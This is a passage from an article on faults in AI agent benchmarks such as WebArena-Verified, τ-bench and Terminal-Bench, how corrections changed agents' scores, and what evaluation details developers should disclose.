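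For the most thorough repair, *WebArena Verified*, researchers audited all 812 tasks, clarified ambiguous instructions, corrected misaligned checks and replaced a method that accepted any answer containing the right text. For tasks that change a site, the new checker examines the stored data. On the one agent they tested, false negatives fell by about 11%. The old checker also gave undeserved passes. In an example from ServiceNow's *WebArena-Verified* documentation, it passed an agent that had to look up some data but only opened the right page and never returned the data. The new checker also requires the agent to report what kind of task it performed.

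The original WebArena is still in use, which makes scores hard to compare. *WebChoreArena* estimates that faults in the original would limit scores to about 80%. According to Steel.dev's *WebArena* page, people completed 78% of tasks in the original study, and the best listed agent result is 74.3%. An agent that scores this close to the estimated limit may be failing few tasks that aren't faulty. *WebArena-Pro*, a newer benchmark with 300 tasks on 20 applications, runs each task in isolation so that one can't affect the next. The best agent on it, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 37%.

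The airline tasks of τ-bench were in worse condition. Princeton's *Benchmark* page lists known problems in 24 of the 50. Some answer keys required the agent to break the airline's policy, for example by cancelling a flight that the policy didn't allow it to cancel, and other tasks asked for actions on dates that had already passed. Agents scored up to 58.8% on all 50 tasks, and Princeton's *Consistency on τ-bench (airline, clean)* lists scores of up to 83.1% on the 26 sound ones. If the same agent achieved both, it passed about a third of the flawed tasks, so a developer can't assume that agents score zero on them. An agent that passes a task with a wrong answer key may have made a mistake.

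τ²-bench inherited some of these problems. Amazon audited it and published a corrected version, which Zhaoyang Wang and colleagues used for their results. Many of those corrections are also in Sierra's *𝜏³-Bench*, along with some from Anthropic. They replace wrong expected actions, remove ambiguities and tighten the scoring for airline, retail and telecom tasks. Sierra, the company behind the benchmark, doesn't give the number of affected tasks or the change in scores in its announcement. systems-analysis.ru's *Τ bench* entry dates the release to March 2026 and notes that the original τ-bench is now marked as outdated. Stanford AIMS Lab's *tau2-bench* page lists τ²-bench as saturated, meaning that the best agents score too high for it to distinguish them well. Any remaining flaws therefore matter more than they used to.

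OSWorld also has a corrected version, OSWorld-Verified, with better tasks and more reliable checkers. Ziyun Zhang and colleagues used it, so known faults in the original can't explain their agents' gains. SWE-bench, a collection of programming problems from real open-source projects, also needed a revision because its checks misjudged some solutions. Willison (2026) reports in *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update* that SWE-bench was still in use that month, when its maintainers tested the current models again.

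Terminal-Bench (2026) tests agents on command-line tasks. Version 2.1, released in May 2026, repaired 28 of its 89 tasks. Most of the agents that its developers compared scored higher on the new version, and Claude Code with Opus 4.6 gained the most, 12.1%. An improvement of that size between two model releases would normally count as real progress.

These corrections mostly raised scores, which fits a pattern of tasks that could not be completed and correct solutions that were marked wrong. It also reflects how people look for faults, since developers have a reason to inspect a task their agent fails, but few investigate one it passes.

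### What developers should disclose

A reader can estimate an agent's true success rate if the developer reports the other quantities in the formula:

s = (score − p) / (f × J)

Suppose an agent scores 45% in a bookstore environment where 90% of tasks are feasible, and the checker fails 10% of correct runs and passes 5% of incorrect ones. Its true success rate on feasible tasks is then

(0.45 − 0.05) / (0.9 × 0.85) ≈ 0.52

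The feasibility figure, f, should come from successful runs that someone has confirmed, or from people attempting a random sample of tasks. Developers should also publish how often those people succeeded when given the same time and information as the agent. This human success rate can't replace f, because people also fail sound tasks, but a task that several people fail is worth checking for faults.

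Estimating a checker's error rates requires reading both the runs it passed and the runs it failed. The rates should be measured on runs from the agent under test, because they can differ between agents. Across the four versions of GPT 5.5, the share of real successes that the checker missed ranged from 16% to 25%. Applying a single average to all four would have corrected some scores too much and others too little. Gan and colleagues recommend publishing the original and corrected scores together, which lets readers compare the result with older ones.

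The version of the benchmark matters for the same reason. WebArena-Verified records a code that identifies the exact tasks and checker used for each result, so that a later correction doesn't change what a score means without anyone noticing. Step limits, resets and task wording can also affect results. *Emergence WebVoyager*, an audit and revision of another web benchmark, found that differences in task wording and operating procedures made it hard to compare agents.

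Finally, developers should list the tasks they excluded and explain why. *Web$hell* (2026), which describes a tool for giving agents access to the web, used 789 of WebArena-Verified's 812 tasks because the other 23 needed a copy of Wikipedia that the researchers couldn't download, a reason unrelated to the agent's performance. The 74.3% score at the top of Steel.dev's list also leaves out some tasks. The agent completed 594 and failed 205, and the other 13 have no result. Counting those 13 as failures would lower the score to 73.2%, a small difference but larger than the gap between some competing agents. Developers should set the rules for exclusions before the test, because removing tasks after seeing which ones an agent failed can raise almost any score.
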